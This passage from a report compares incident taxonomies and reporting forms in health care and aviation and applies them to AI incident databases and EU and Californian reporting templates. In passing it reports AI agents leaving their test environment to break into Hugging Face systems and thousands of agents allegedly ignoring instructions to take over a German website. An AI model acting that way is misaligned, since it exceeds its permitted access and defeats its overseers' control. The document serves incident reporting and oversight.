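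The two fields also expected different things from a taxonomy. WHO's guidance reproduces Macrae's comparison, in which other industries use "pragmatic" taxonomies that are good enough for basic analysis and for finding old reports, while health care expects its taxonomies to explain complex realities. The ICPS, with 600 concepts, and aviation's taxonomy, with 36 categories, fit that comparison fairly well.

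### Separate forms for separate kinds of event

The Common Formats instead divide the problem into parts. AHRQ's *Common Formats for Patient Safety Data Collection* (2024) lists event reporting formats for hospitals, nursing homes and community pharmacies, and one for diagnostic safety in every setting. The hospital format has forms for particular kinds of event, such as a medication form with 31 questions. Specialists can then work on the drug questions without settling how to classify everything else that goes wrong in a hospital. This division works less well for an event such as the morphine overdose, which involves both a drug and a device.

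AHRQ has convened a federal work group since February 2005 to help develop and maintain the formats. The group includes the main health agencies and the departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs. AHRQ then invites public comment on each draft, an expert panel reviews the draft, and AHRQ revises it. In March 2024, AHRQ gave the public about a month to comment on a new hospital format for finding adverse events in patients' records. Every step in this account is consultation, and comments on a draft are weak evidence of whether a nurse can choose the right answers on the form.

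Duke University's hospitals provide better evidence of what happens when staff use a module. *Towards the creation of a flexible classification scheme* (Whitehurst, Schroder and colleagues, 2012) describes how Duke rebuilt its reporting forms for blood transfusions and laboratory tests. Until then, staff had to report laboratory problems under "treatment and testing", along with physiotherapy. Many couldn't find the right place and chose "miscellaneous". A team of seven, including three front-line staff, used the ICPS classes as a framework and added items from a transfusion reporting scheme, the Common Formats, regulators' requirements and Duke's own records. Duke's new transfusion scheme has 129 items and its laboratory scheme has 15.

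Duke staff reporting an incident answered questions in everyday hospital language, and the database mapped each answer to an ICPS class, so staff did not have to learn WHO's terms. Clinicians and safety leaders tested the form in two phases before its release and asked for only minor changes.

After the launch, laboratory reports rose significantly, while transfusion reports fell from about 102 to 92 a month among inpatients but stayed at about the same share of all reports. Filling in a report took slightly longer. The new category may not account for the whole rise in laboratory reports. To count laboratory events before the change, Whitehurst and colleagues searched the reports under "treatment and testing", so they probably missed events that staff had put under "miscellaneous". They also did not formally test the form's reliability, so it is unknown whether two nurses would have filled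 it in the same way.

### Whether agreement on wording carries over to coding

The evidence is mixed on whether people can classify incidents consistently once experts have agreed on concepts and definitions, as the WHO project assumed they could.

In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers independently classified 40 investigations with the ICPS. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.95 for the main incident type and 0.82 one level down. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* uses the ICPS's 13 broad incident types as the best fit for its data.

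But the two researchers who agreed so well had first classified 20 other investigations together. They probably agreed then on how to handle many of the doubtful cases, much as the CAST/ICAO team does in its usage notes. They were also reading completed investigations, which usually contain far more detail than a first report from a ward. Their result shows that a practised pair can apply the framework consistently. It is weak evidence that hundreds of nurses who have never met could do the same, and it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from WHO's wording and how much from the practice.

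Mitchell and Faris found that other parts of the framework, developed through the same consensus process, were unusable without more work. In the warfarin example, too, experts can all accept the definitions of "incident type" and "contributing factor" and still disagree about which one describes the fall. Agreement on wording helps, because coders who understand a term differently are unlikely to apply it the same way, but it is a poor predictor of consistent coding. Asking ten of the experts to code the same few cases separately would probably have revealed the warfarin problem in an afternoon.

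Of the methods described here, aviation's use of a standing team produced the list that outsiders could use most easily. The subject may also have helped, since an aircraft leaving a runway is easier to recognise than a failure of clinical management. None of these studies had the same coders use lists built by different methods, so they cannot show how much the team and the subject each contributed.

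### How the AI lists were made

CSET's AI Harm Framework sorts incidents by harm. Coders first look for an AI system, someone or something that was or could have been harmed, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. They then classify the harm, for example as an injury or a financial loss. This suits a database that relies on the press, because news stories usually report who was hurt. But it also groups very different failures together. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can both cause physical injury, but an engineer would learn little from seeing them in the same category. Harm categories are also almost no use for an event like the 20 visa applications.

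Researchers at MIT built their domain taxonomy to classify AI risks, which they collected from existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains, including misinformation, malicious actors, and the failures and limitations of AI systems. MIT later applied the taxonomy to incidents, with a language model as the coder. Overlapping entries matter little in a list of risks, which has to cover things that have never happened, but they cause trouble when coding incidents. The fake video of Olena Zelenska, for example, fits both "misinformation" and "malicious actors", so the coder needs either a rule for choosing between them or permission to use both. Like WHO, MIT started from existing schemes and tried to reconcile them, which is a sensible way to avoid gaps but doesn't show where coders will hesitate.

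The AIID hosts several taxonomies instead of choosing one, so the same incident can have a CSET code for its harm and a Goals, Methods and Failures code for its technical cause. This is reasonable in a young field, where nobody knows which categories will be useful. But nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database, so an analyst cannot use them to count all its incidents of each kind, and the coded records may not be typical of the rest.

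Comparing the AIID with other databases is harder still. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares its fields with those of AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents and controversies. The AIID had no fields for the AI system's name, purpose or technology, or for the sector affected. AIAAIC had all of these, but no field for the people harmed and no summary of the incident. Neither had fields for the incident's cause or severity, or for the system's version.

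Agarwal and Nene propose a single schema of 30 fields to replace both. They also propose a taxonomy for telecommunications, energy and similar infrastructure. Its incident types can overlap, which is the kind of problem usage notes are meant to solve. For example, a blackout that an AI maintenance system failed to predict fits both "network disruption", which includes power grid failures, and "predictive maintenance failure", which includes unpredicted power outages.

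Aviation's list has plain names for what happened and a rule for each hard case, and none of these AI lists closely matches it. A similar entry for AI would not be hard to write. For example, coders might use "agent leaves its test environment" whenever an agent reaches a system that the test was meant to keep it out of, even if it does no damage there. They would not use it when a person gave the agent access on purpose, and they would add "unauthorised access" if the agent also entered another organisation's computers. The Hugging Face break-in would then get both codes.

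### One taxonomy or several

The argument for a single taxonomy is older than patient safety. In 1837 William Farr, the first medical statistician at the General Register Office in London, complained that doctors had three or four names for the same disease and used each name for several diseases. He thought a uniform list was worth having, "however imperfect", and compared it to weights and measures in the physical sciences. An international congress took up the idea in 1853, and the result eventually became the International Classification of Diseases. Sherman and colleagues present the ICPS as the same project for patient safety. For AI, a common list would let a regulator in Brussels and an editor at the AIID compare their records and see whether a kind of failure was occurring in several countries at once.

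There are also good reasons for having several lists. Agarwal and Nene want one schema for all sectors but a separate taxonomy for each, because a general list would miss what matters in, say, a telephone network. People who study causes need different categories from people who study harm. Sherman and colleagues also warned that changing the structure of existing reporting systems to fit a shared list, the ICPS, might be costly, and that users would adopt it only if the benefits clearly outweighed the costs. The CAST/ICAO team offers its definitions as a "target" for organisations planning new systems and does not expect anyone to change an existing system at once.

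In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, Jabin (2026) doubts that any list of categories can settle how to classify an incident. In his example, a hospital's ordering software lets a doctor enter the same prescription twice. Different schemes might lead a coder to call this a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. Jabin argues that finer categories would only shift the difficulty elsewhere, because all four interacted to cause the incident and a category picks out one. He does not test this argument, and letting coders assign several codes to an incident answers part of it. His warning still applies to AI agents, whose failures often involve a model, its instructions, its tools and the people supervising it.

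Several of the older systems compromise by combining broad categories with more detailed ones. Aviation uses its 36 categories for every occurrence and has a separate, more detailed taxonomy for engine failures. Duke kept WHO's broad classes and added its own items under them. An AI database could do the same, with a short list of event categories for every record and specialist taxonomies for the records where someone has the information and time to use them. The short list would have to come first. An analyst could learn more about how the AIID's incidents compare from a dozen rough categories applied to the whole database than from several careful taxonomies that each cover only a part.

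## The report form, its required fields and its follow-up reports

Each extra field on a report form can make the record more useful, but it also takes time that a nurse or an engineer may not have. At Duke, staff who couldn't quickly find the right heading chose "miscellaneous", and a long form encourages similar shortcuts. Sidhu and colleagues point out that long forms and wide reporting duties also burden the recipient, particularly if someone has to review every report by hand. WHO and the European Union both dealt with these problems by defining a small set of basic fields. Aviation systems also let reporters answer the harder questions later.

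### Small sets of required fields

WHO followed its framework of about 600 concepts with the much smaller Minimal Information Model for Patient Safety. The *Minimal Information Model User Guide* gives two reasons for it. Reporting systems had difficulty extracting practical information from the vast amount of data they collected, and many countries had not started collecting incident reports nationally. The model is meant as a simple starting tool, limited to basics such as when and where an incident happened, its type and its outcome, with room for free text. A health ministry with no national data loses little by starting there, since it can add fields once it knows which questions it wants to answer.

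Aviation requires more fields. Under Article 7 of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), occurrence reports must contain at least the information listed in the regulation's Annex I. ECCAIRS's coding guidance (2022) divides the annex into 41 fields. Fifteen of these, including the headline, date, place, occurrence category and narrative, apply to all occurrences. The other 26 concern aircraft, air traffic services, aerodromes, and damage or injury, so many of them won't be relevant to a given event.

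The guidance runs to 46 pages, or about a page for each field. Some of its rules look fussy. Coders must enter a Norwegian aircraft's registration with the hyphen, as LN-BKA rather than LNBKA, presumably because a search for one form would miss the other. A flight from Paris to Sydney with a planned stop in Doha counts as two flights. Headlines leave out the aircraft type and location, which have their own fields, so "Airspace infringement by military aircraft" is enough.

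Under the rule for event types, coders list every relevant event in chronological order, not only the most dramatic one. In the guidance's example, an aircraft abandons its landing because another aircraft is on the runway. The coder records four events: call sign confusion, a departure from the taxi clearance, a runway incursion and the abandoned landing. If the coder recorded only the abandoned landing, a search for call sign confusion would miss the case.

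AI forms need rules like these at least as much. "Model" could mean a product, the language model behind it or the exact version running at the time of the incident. Three people reporting the same chatbot could give three different correct answers. A line of guidance and an example under the field would probably prevent most of these inconsistencies.

### Unknown, not applicable and blank

Suppose an AI incident database has 100 records and a field for whether a person was supervising the system. Thirty records have "yes", 20 have "no" and 50 are blank. The share of incidents without supervision could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on what the blanks mean.

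Suppose the form had required an answer, and that 40 of those 50 reporters had chosen "not applicable" because the system only generated text and took no actions, while the other ten had chosen "unknown". The question then applies to 60 incidents, and nobody was supervising in 20 to 30 of them, or a third to a half. The required answer makes the range much narrower without any further investigation.

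The ECCAIRS guidance keeps five such answers apart.

| Answer | When the coder uses it |
|---|---|
| Unknown | An aircraft was involved, but the reporter does not know its serial number |
| Not reported | Nobody gave the location, though someone might be able to establish it |
| Not applicable | The problem affects a whole fleet, so there is no single serial number to enter |
| Not determined | Two aircraft collided on the ground, and the authority cannot classify the event until it knows the damage |
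| None | The aircraft was not damaged |

The guidance isn't perfectly consistent. For a location, "unknown" means nobody can establish the place, while for a serial number it only means the reporter doesn't know it. A coder who learned the word from one field could easily misuse it in the other. A few fields may also stay empty. For example, coders leave the number of people injured blank if nobody was injured, which is safe because a separate field for the level of injury should then contain "none".

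For AI incidents, the most important distinction is probably between "none" and "not determined". A developer whose agents have entered another company's servers may not know for days whether the agents copied personal data. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", the developer has to guess, and "no" is the more comfortable guess. Someone reading the record a year later couldn't tell whether "no" was a guess or a finding.

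Dates need similar care. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

### What free text preserves

Aviation's list of event types has more than 3,000 values, but it can't replace a description. Veron and Balzano (2026) coded a short report in *Guidance to comply with the EASA occurrence reporting requirements*, a webinar for companies that manage aircraft upkeep. The report described a crew flying at 37,000 feet who got a cabin pressure warning, put on oxygen masks, made an emergency descent, declared a mayday and landed safely. The coded version has five events: a cabin decompression, a warning, the use of masks, the emergency descent and the mayday call.

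An analyst could use those codes to find the case among thousands of others. But the first code records an actual decompression, although the crew reported only a warning. The coder may well be right, but an analyst studying false warnings would need the crew's own words to check that, including their remark about the pressure in their ears, which none of the five codes captures.

ECCAIRS has separate fields for the reporter's own description and the authority's narrative, which summarises all the reports of the same occurrence and can include the analysis and conclusions. Organisations and authorities must remove personal details from the reporter's description, but they may not remove anything else. A later reader can find mistakes in the summary by checking it against the original description.

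An AI record could do the same for an event with several witnesses. For the Hugging Face break-in, the record would hold Hugging Face's account, OpenAI's account and an editor's summary of both. The editor would update the summary as more facts came out and leave the two original accounts unchanged.

Free text is a bad place for information that people need to search for. Veron and Balzano find that companies sometimes provide a part or serial number without entering it in the dedicated field, or mention a document without attaching it. An authority searching that field for every failure of a part would then miss the report. A search by model version would likewise miss an AI incident report that gave the version only in the narrative.

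Article 7 of the EU regulation requires organisations and authorities to check for this kind of problem through processes that improve the consistency of their data, particularly between the information they first collect and the report they store. It doesn't prescribe a method. An AI regulator could begin by comparing each follow-up report with the first one, field by field, and asking the company about every unexplained change.

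### Staged reporting in aviation

Under the EU regulation, a pilot or engineer with a duty to report must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of an occurrence. The organisation must then notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the organisation identifies a safety risk in its analysis, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original notification, and final results, where required, normally within three months. The first report can be short because the authority knows roughly when to expect the rest.

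Many occurrences need only one report. Veron and Balzano describe two routes for the companies in their audience. A company can report some low-risk events to EASA as "closed on issue", meaning there will be no follow-up because the company has nothing to correct. It can do the same when another organisation, such as the aircraft's designer, is responsible for the problem. If the risk is high enough to need further investigation, the company reports the event as "open". It then sends one or more follow-ups and a final report with a risk assessment and the corrective action, which EASA reviews. In both cases the company must explain its choice of route.

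A field's value may also change between the initial and final reports. In ECCAIRS, the field for how far air traffic management contributed to an occurrence depends on a risk assessment, so the guidance warns coders to check it for updates.

### The AI templates field by field

Five sets of fields for AI incidents are worth comparing, though they differ widely in status. The OECD's 29 criteria are a proposed international benchmark. CSET's key components, published in 2025, are proposed for a mandatory regime and draw on reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity.

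The European Commission has written two templates for reporting serious AI incidents. It published the first, for high-risk systems, as a draft in September 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), this template is meant to align with the OECD's framework. The second is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). This template follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

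California has a working portal for reporting AI incidents. The statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the state to set up a reporting mechanism that includes the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The table's OECD and CSET entries mostly follow Sidhu and colleagues' comparison, and its entries for general-purpose models follow act legal's account of the template.

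| Subject | OECD | CSET | EU draft for high-risk systems | EU template for general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Included | Included | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start and end, approximate if necessary | Date of the incident |
| System and version | Whether several systems interacted | System cards, model cards and datasheets | EU database number, name, serial number, software version | The model involved | No separate item |
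| Deployment context | Context of use and the system's autonomy | Context and circumstances | Intended purpose, type of operator | No separate item | Whether the model was in internal use |
| Cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse | Detailed categories | What went wrong and the likely cause, in free text | The chain of events | No separate item |
| Harm | Type, severity and groups affected | Type, severity, frequency and whether it can be remedied | Type of harm, number of users affected | The harm and its victims | Only as a reason why the incident qualifies |
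| Left for later | Little, since causes are part of the first report | Facts for an investigative agency to uncover | Root causes, or why the event was not reportable after all | Root causes and related patterns, such as near misses | No separate item |

The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) looks like an adaptation of the form that manufacturers use for medical devices in the EU. It has fields for the "manufacturer awareness date", the lot number and the firmware version. It also has a good system of stages, borrowed from medicine. The company marks each report as initial, follow-up, combined or final, and enters the date on which it expects to send the next one. Because the company can close a case as "non-reportable" and explain why, it can report early without committing itself to the view that the incident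 was serious. Signing the form is also not an admission that its system failed.

The fields for identifying the product have carried over less well. Suppose a company sells software for screening job applicants that runs on another developer's language model. The draft has a field called "model", but it is next to the catalogue number and seems to mean the model of the product. The draft has no separate field for the language model or its version. The company also has to estimate the number of "users affected", although the users of such software are recruiters and the people it harms are applicants. The company can mention the language model and the affected applicants in the free-text description, but an authority couldn't reliably search for them there. None of the draft's tick-box questions has "unknown" as an answer.

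The template for general-purpose models handles missing information better. According to act legal, developers may approximate dates, and they must say so if they initially lack some of the information. The detail required depends on the severity of the incident. Developers must also describe the evidence of the model's involvement and include any recommendations they have for the authorities.

The template is weaker on reporting stages. The lawyers at act legal would have expected a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template lacks one. Without one, an official who sees that the root cause analysis is blank can't tell from the form whether it is overdue or not yet required. A single tick box would resolve this ambiguity.

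The OECD and CSET want much more about causes in the first report, which would produce richer records if the reporter knew the answers. Sidhu and colleagues have the opposite worry about the Commission's approach, that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows. Both concerns seem right, and collecting information about causes in stages resolves most of the conflict. The first report can have a free-text box for the suspected cause, and the final report can have the categories. CSET recognises that reporters won't know everything, and recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that can't be determined at the time of reporting.

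California's four-item list is the closest in approach to WHO's minimal model. It is short enough that a developer has no excuse for delay, and two of the items are free text. The list is too short, though, because it omits the model's name and version. A developer would probably name the model in its statement, but different developers could write the name in different ways. The portal can include more fields than the statute requires, and a field for the exact version would be the most useful addition.

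### How long AI companies have

The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. In the table, the deadlines for high-risk systems come from Sidhu and colleagues' description of Article 73, and those for general-purpose models come from act legal's account of the Code of Practice.

| Report | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
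| First report: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| First report: death | 10 days | 10 days |
| First report: other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates | On the date the company gives in its last report | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | No fixed limit in the draft template | Within 60 days of resolution |

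Californian developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Sidhu and colleagues add that the 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority, not necessarily the Office of Emergency Services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, so developers have a good reason to label any guesses in their reports.

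Aviation's first deadline is the same for every reportable occurrence, whereas under the EU's AI rules a company has to classify the harm before it knows how long it has to report. This can be difficult, because it may be impossible to tell within two days whether the disruption of a power grid is irreversible. The Code of Practice makes this slightly easier, because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day limit. But the company still has to judge how bad the disruption is. The sensible course is to use the shortest deadline that might apply and correct the classification afterwards.

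The deadline for the final analysis is also looser than in aviation. An airline must normally submit its final analysis within three months of the first notification. A developer of a general-purpose model must submit it within 60 days of "resolution", so a company that regards an incident as unresolved can keep sending monthly updates for a long time. Sidhu and colleagues found a related gap in the Commission's template, which includes an end date but doesn't define it. The date could be when the company fixed the system, when the harm stopped or when someone remedied the harm.

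The Code of Practice lets developers group several similar incidents in one report, as long as they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. This rule suits AI particularly well. If a chatbot makes the same dangerous mistake in 400 conversations, the developer can send one report for all of them.

### What a developer knows on the first day

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of which fields belong in a first report. The table gives an estimate of when a developer in OpenAI's position could fill in each kind of field, counting from the day it connects the break-in with its own evaluation.

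| When | What the developer could fill in |
|---|---|
| First day | Time of detection, names and versions of the models, whether the use was internal, the task and tools the agents had, what the company has done to stop them |
| First two weeks | When the episode began, how many agents took part, which outside organisations they reached, a provisional sequence of events |
| After an investigation | Why the agents left the test environment, why the safeguards failed, everything they copied or changed, whether earlier tests had shown the same behaviour |

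The company already has most of the facts in the first row in its own systems, so there is little reason to make any of them optional. Deployment context belongs in that row too. A developer running an internal evaluation knows what the agents were told to do and which tools they had, but the general-purpose template has no separate item for this, and California's covers only whether the use was internal.

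The second row is harder to fill in than the templates suggest. The Code of Practice includes the chain of events in the first report, which may be due after two days. By then a company can describe what it has seen, but reconstructing what many agents did, and in what order, takes longer. The form should label this answer as provisional and include the field again in the next update. Similarly, Sidhu and colleagues note that a reporter may not know at first how many people were harmed or whether the harm can be remedied, and they suggest making such fields optional or leaving them for a follow-up.

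The third row covers root causes. The final report under the Code of Practice has to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Developers can't describe these if the logs no longer exist. Information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten, according to act legal, so the Commission wants developers to keep track of it before anything goes wrong. Developers must then keep the documentation for at least five years.

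On the first day, an outsider may know what harm occurred but not which model caused it. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew which of its systems had been affected, but OpenAI had not yet revealed that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could have completed the fields for harm but would have had to enter "unknown" for the model's name. The form for outsiders should therefore require less about the system and more about what happened to them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that California's portal accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. However, a member of the public will rarely know whether an incident involved internal use, which is one of the four items.

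Developers who sign the Code of Practice must also look for incidents that they did not detect themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources they must monitor. They must also give users and companies that build on their models a clear way to report incidents. A developer could detect such an incident months after it started, and a form with only one date would not show the delay.

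### The first reports to the European Commission

In early September 2026 the Commission was investigating an incident from May in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken control of a German website. A spokesman said that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

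Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not submit an official incident report in another case, known as the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesman confirmed this, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The Commission may have learned the facts a report would have contained by talking to OpenAI, but conversations don't produce a record with the same fields as other records.

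When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about the number of incidents, it also asked, according to Uuk, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It probably asked some of these questions because the companies had not formally reported every incident, but the form may also be part of the reason. In the general-purpose template, one of the nine items covers the company's response, including changes to its practices, at least for a single incident. None specifically covers the countries affected, although an EU regulator was always likely to want this information.

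## Classifying causes

The final report on an incident is supposed to explain why it happened, and a coder then turns that explanation into codes. HFACS is aviation's best-known scheme for classifying human and organisational causes, and at least one proposal for AI agents draws on it.

### Reason's model and the 19 categories of HFACS

HFACS grew out of the work of James Reason, who also helped review WHO's framework. In his 1990 model, originally about nuclear power plant operators, an operator's mistake is only the last in a series of failures. For example, an airline short of money might cut training. A supervisor then has to give a difficult flight to two inexperienced pilots, who communicate badly, and one makes an error. Reason called the error an *active failure* and the earlier problems *latent failures*, because they can go unnoticed for weeks before they contribute to an accident.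 Safety specialists call this the "Swiss cheese" model, after drawings in which each level is a slice of cheese and the failures are its holes.

Shappell and Wiegmann liked the model but thought it too vague for investigators because it never defined the holes. They worked out definitions from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined them with data from the Army, the Air Force, the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American civil aviation accidents. Their 2000 version had 17 categories on four levels. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) used a version with two more categories, for the physical and the technological environment.

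| Level | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | A slip in a practised action, such as missing a checklist item |
| | Decision error | A plan that goes as intended but is wrong for the situation |
| | Perceptual error | A wrong response to poor or misleading sensory information |
| | Routine violation | Habitual rule-breaking that managers tolerate |
| | Exceptional violation | Isolated rule-breaking that managers do not tolerate |
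| Preconditions | Physical environment | Weather, lighting, heat, terrain |
| | Technological environment | The design of controls, displays, checklists and automation |
| | Adverse mental state | Distraction, mental fatigue, overconfidence |
| | Adverse physiological state | Illness, intoxication, disorientation |
| | Physical or mental limitation | A task beyond the person's eyesight, skill or available time |
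| | Crew resource management | Poor communication or coordination |
| | Personal readiness | Arriving unfit for duty, for example without enough rest |
| Supervision | Inadequate supervision | Too little training, guidance or oversight |
| | Planned inappropriate operations | Schedules or crew pairings that create unacceptable risk |
| | Failure to correct a known problem | Letting a known deficiency continue |
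| | Supervisory violation | Knowingly breaking rules, such as letting an unqualified pilot fly |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | Decisions about staff, money and equipment |
| | Organisational climate | The chain of command, policies and culture |
| | Operational process | Time pressure, procedures and safety programmes |

Some boundaries between categories are finer than they appear in the table. A pilot approaching a runway over dark, featureless ground may feel that the aircraft is higher than it is. The illusion is an adverse physiological state, and only the pilot's wrong response to it is a perceptual error. Shappell and Wiegmann classify ignoring the rules on rest before a flight as a problem of personal readiness rather than a violation, because it does not usually happen in the cockpit. Routine and exceptional violations can look identical, but an investigator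 who finds a routine one must then look for the supervisors who tolerated it.

By 2000 the US armed forces had applied HFACS to about 1,000 aviation accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, then tried it on 119 accidents involving scheduled airlines and commuter carriers. The NTSB had identified 319 human causal factors in these accidents, and a psychologist and a pilot found a category for every one. The categories had been drawn up for naval pilots but needed no additions for civilian ones. This is a fairly modest success, because a category as broad as "decision error" can cover many different errors.

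### Why the Defense Department added 147 nanocodes

About 60 per cent of those 119 accidents involved at least one skill-based error. An airline can do little with that finding because it cannot train pilots against skill-based errors in general. *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008) reports that critics found HFACS too coarse to detect specific operational problems or suggest remedies for them.

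The Defense Department also wanted its services to be able to pool their data. In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense challenged them to cut accidents by at least half within two years. The department's guide that followed, *Department of Defense Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DOD HFACS)*, describes a working group assigned to promote one scheme and one set of terms for the whole department. It also says that investigation boards used to leave human factors to their medical member, who sometimes reached conclusions quite different from the board's own. In 2005 the services agreed to use the new version for accidents of every kind, including those on the ground, at sea and off duty.

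The new version keeps the four levels but rearranges some of the categories and divides the categories into 147 *nanocodes*. Six of these cover skill-based errors, including "checklist error", "breakdown in visual scan" and "inadequate anti-g straining maneuver". Fighter pilots perform this maneuver by tensing their muscles to stay conscious in a tight turn. A flying instructor can address each of these errors in training.

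However, the extra detail is unevenly spread. Of the 147 nanocodes, 89 describe what the individual or crew did, their condition or how they worked together. Another 19 cover the environment, and the remaining 39 cover supervision and the organisation. There are 16 codes for adverse physiological states but only five for organisational climate. An analyst can therefore learn much more about a pilot's physical condition than about problems in the squadron. Finer codes also give coders more ways to disagree, as O'Connor found when naval aviators tried them.

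### Finding a factor and naming it

A coder reading a narrative has to find the contributing factors and then choose a code for each. Coders can disagree at either step. Suppose the report on the morphine overdose mentions that two nurses were off sick that day. One coder records this as a contributing factor, while another treats it as background and leaves it out. Both record that the nurse entered 10 instead of 1, but one codes it as a skill-based error (a slip of the finger) and the other as a decision error (the nurse misunderstood the prescription).

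Better definitions might settle the second disagreement but would not help with the first, which needs either a rule about what counts as a contributing factor or a report that explains whether the absences made any difference.

Both civil aviation studies tested only how coders classified factors that had already been identified. Wiegmann and Shappell's coders worked from the factors in the NTSB's findings, and Shappell and colleagues told theirs not to add any. This was sensible, since the coders had no evidence beyond the files. But an editor of an AI incident database starts from news stories and has to identify the factors before classifying them. The coders' success at classifying is therefore weak evidence that the editor will succeed at both.

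The U.S. Department of Defense's current guide, *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), explicitly separates finding causes from coding them. Investigators first determine all the factors that caused the accident, then work out how the factors are related, and only then assign codes. Finally, they write a statement of the evidence for each code. If they have trouble writing one, the code probably does not apply. The guide warns that arguments over codes easily distract from the facts, and advises investigators to mark a disputed code and come back to it later.

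An AI schema could use the same order with little extra work. It would need a free-text field for each factor, which coders would fill in before choosing a code, and a link to the passage that supports the factor. A reviewer could then see whether two coders had found different factors or had only labelled the same factor differently.

### Why so many codes fall on the pilot

Shappell and colleagues had six pilots code 1,020 commercial accidents from 1990 to 2002. Skill-based errors appeared in 56.5 per cent of the accidents and decision errors in 36.7 per cent. Inadequate supervision appeared in 3.5 per cent, and the most common organisational category, operational process, in 4.9 per cent. "Failure to correct a known problem" did not appear. In the earlier study, only 16 per cent of accidents had any supervisory or organisational factor.

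Reason's model predicts that supervisors and organisations contribute to far more accidents than this. Wiegmann and Shappell suggest that either supervisors and organisations matter less in commercial aviation than the model implies, or they contribute to most accidents but investigators do not identify their role. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because the coders worked only with what the NTSB had found. The later study is also biased because it included only accidents involving crew or supervisor error.

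A 1982 crash makes the second explanation believable. An airliner took off from Washington in icing conditions and crashed into the Potomac River after the captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concerns about the engine instruments. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the decision to pair the two men may have been equally responsible, but the accident report did not specifically address it. A coder working from that report would have found plenty of information about the captain's actions but none about the pairing decision.

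Defenders of HFACS can reply that the reports are at fault, and that the scheme helps correct this when investigators use it from the start. The Defense Department's questions for every accident cover gaps in training, supervisors' decisions, lack of resources and poor written standards. An investigator who has to answer them will probably interview more than the pilot. This is a good argument for using HFACS as a checklist during an investigation, but it does not help anyone who codes old files or press reports.

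The department also requires investigators to find at least one individual precondition for every unsafe act, whatever the supervisors or the organisation contributed, but its guide has no matching rule for the higher levels. Some of the clustering in its data will therefore come from this rule.

### Lost links, AcciMap and hindsight

Reason's model describes how failures at one level lead to failures at another, but a list of HFACS codes does not record those connections. In 1972 the crew of an airliner near Miami became absorbed in a burnt-out indicator light. Someone accidentally disconnected the control that held the aircraft's altitude, nobody was watching the instruments, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. A coder using HFACS might record a failure of crew resource management and a skill-based error. The same two codes would fit a crew that lost altitude first and then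 started arguing about a light.

In the Defense Department's second step, investigators work out how the factors are related, which deals with this problem in their report. But the connections will still be lost if the database stores only the codes.

AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, shows how the causes of an incident are connected. The analyst places the factors on a chart whose levels run from government and regulators at the top, through company management and supervisors, to people's actions and the equipment at the bottom, and draws arrows from each factor to the ones it contributed to. On a map of the morphine overdose, one chain might lead from the hospital's budget to unfilled posts, and from there to a ward where nobody was free to check the pump. Another would lead from the manufacturer's keypad design to the wrong rate. Both chains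 would end at the overdose, which ran for half an hour. A manager can see from the map that more staff would break the first chain and a different pump would break the second.

The original method lets analysts word each factor as they like, which makes accidents hard to compare. Safety researchers have since added standard contributing-factor codes for each level, so every box on the map has both a code and a description. Analysts can then count factors and the connections between them, such as how often unfilled posts led to missed checks.

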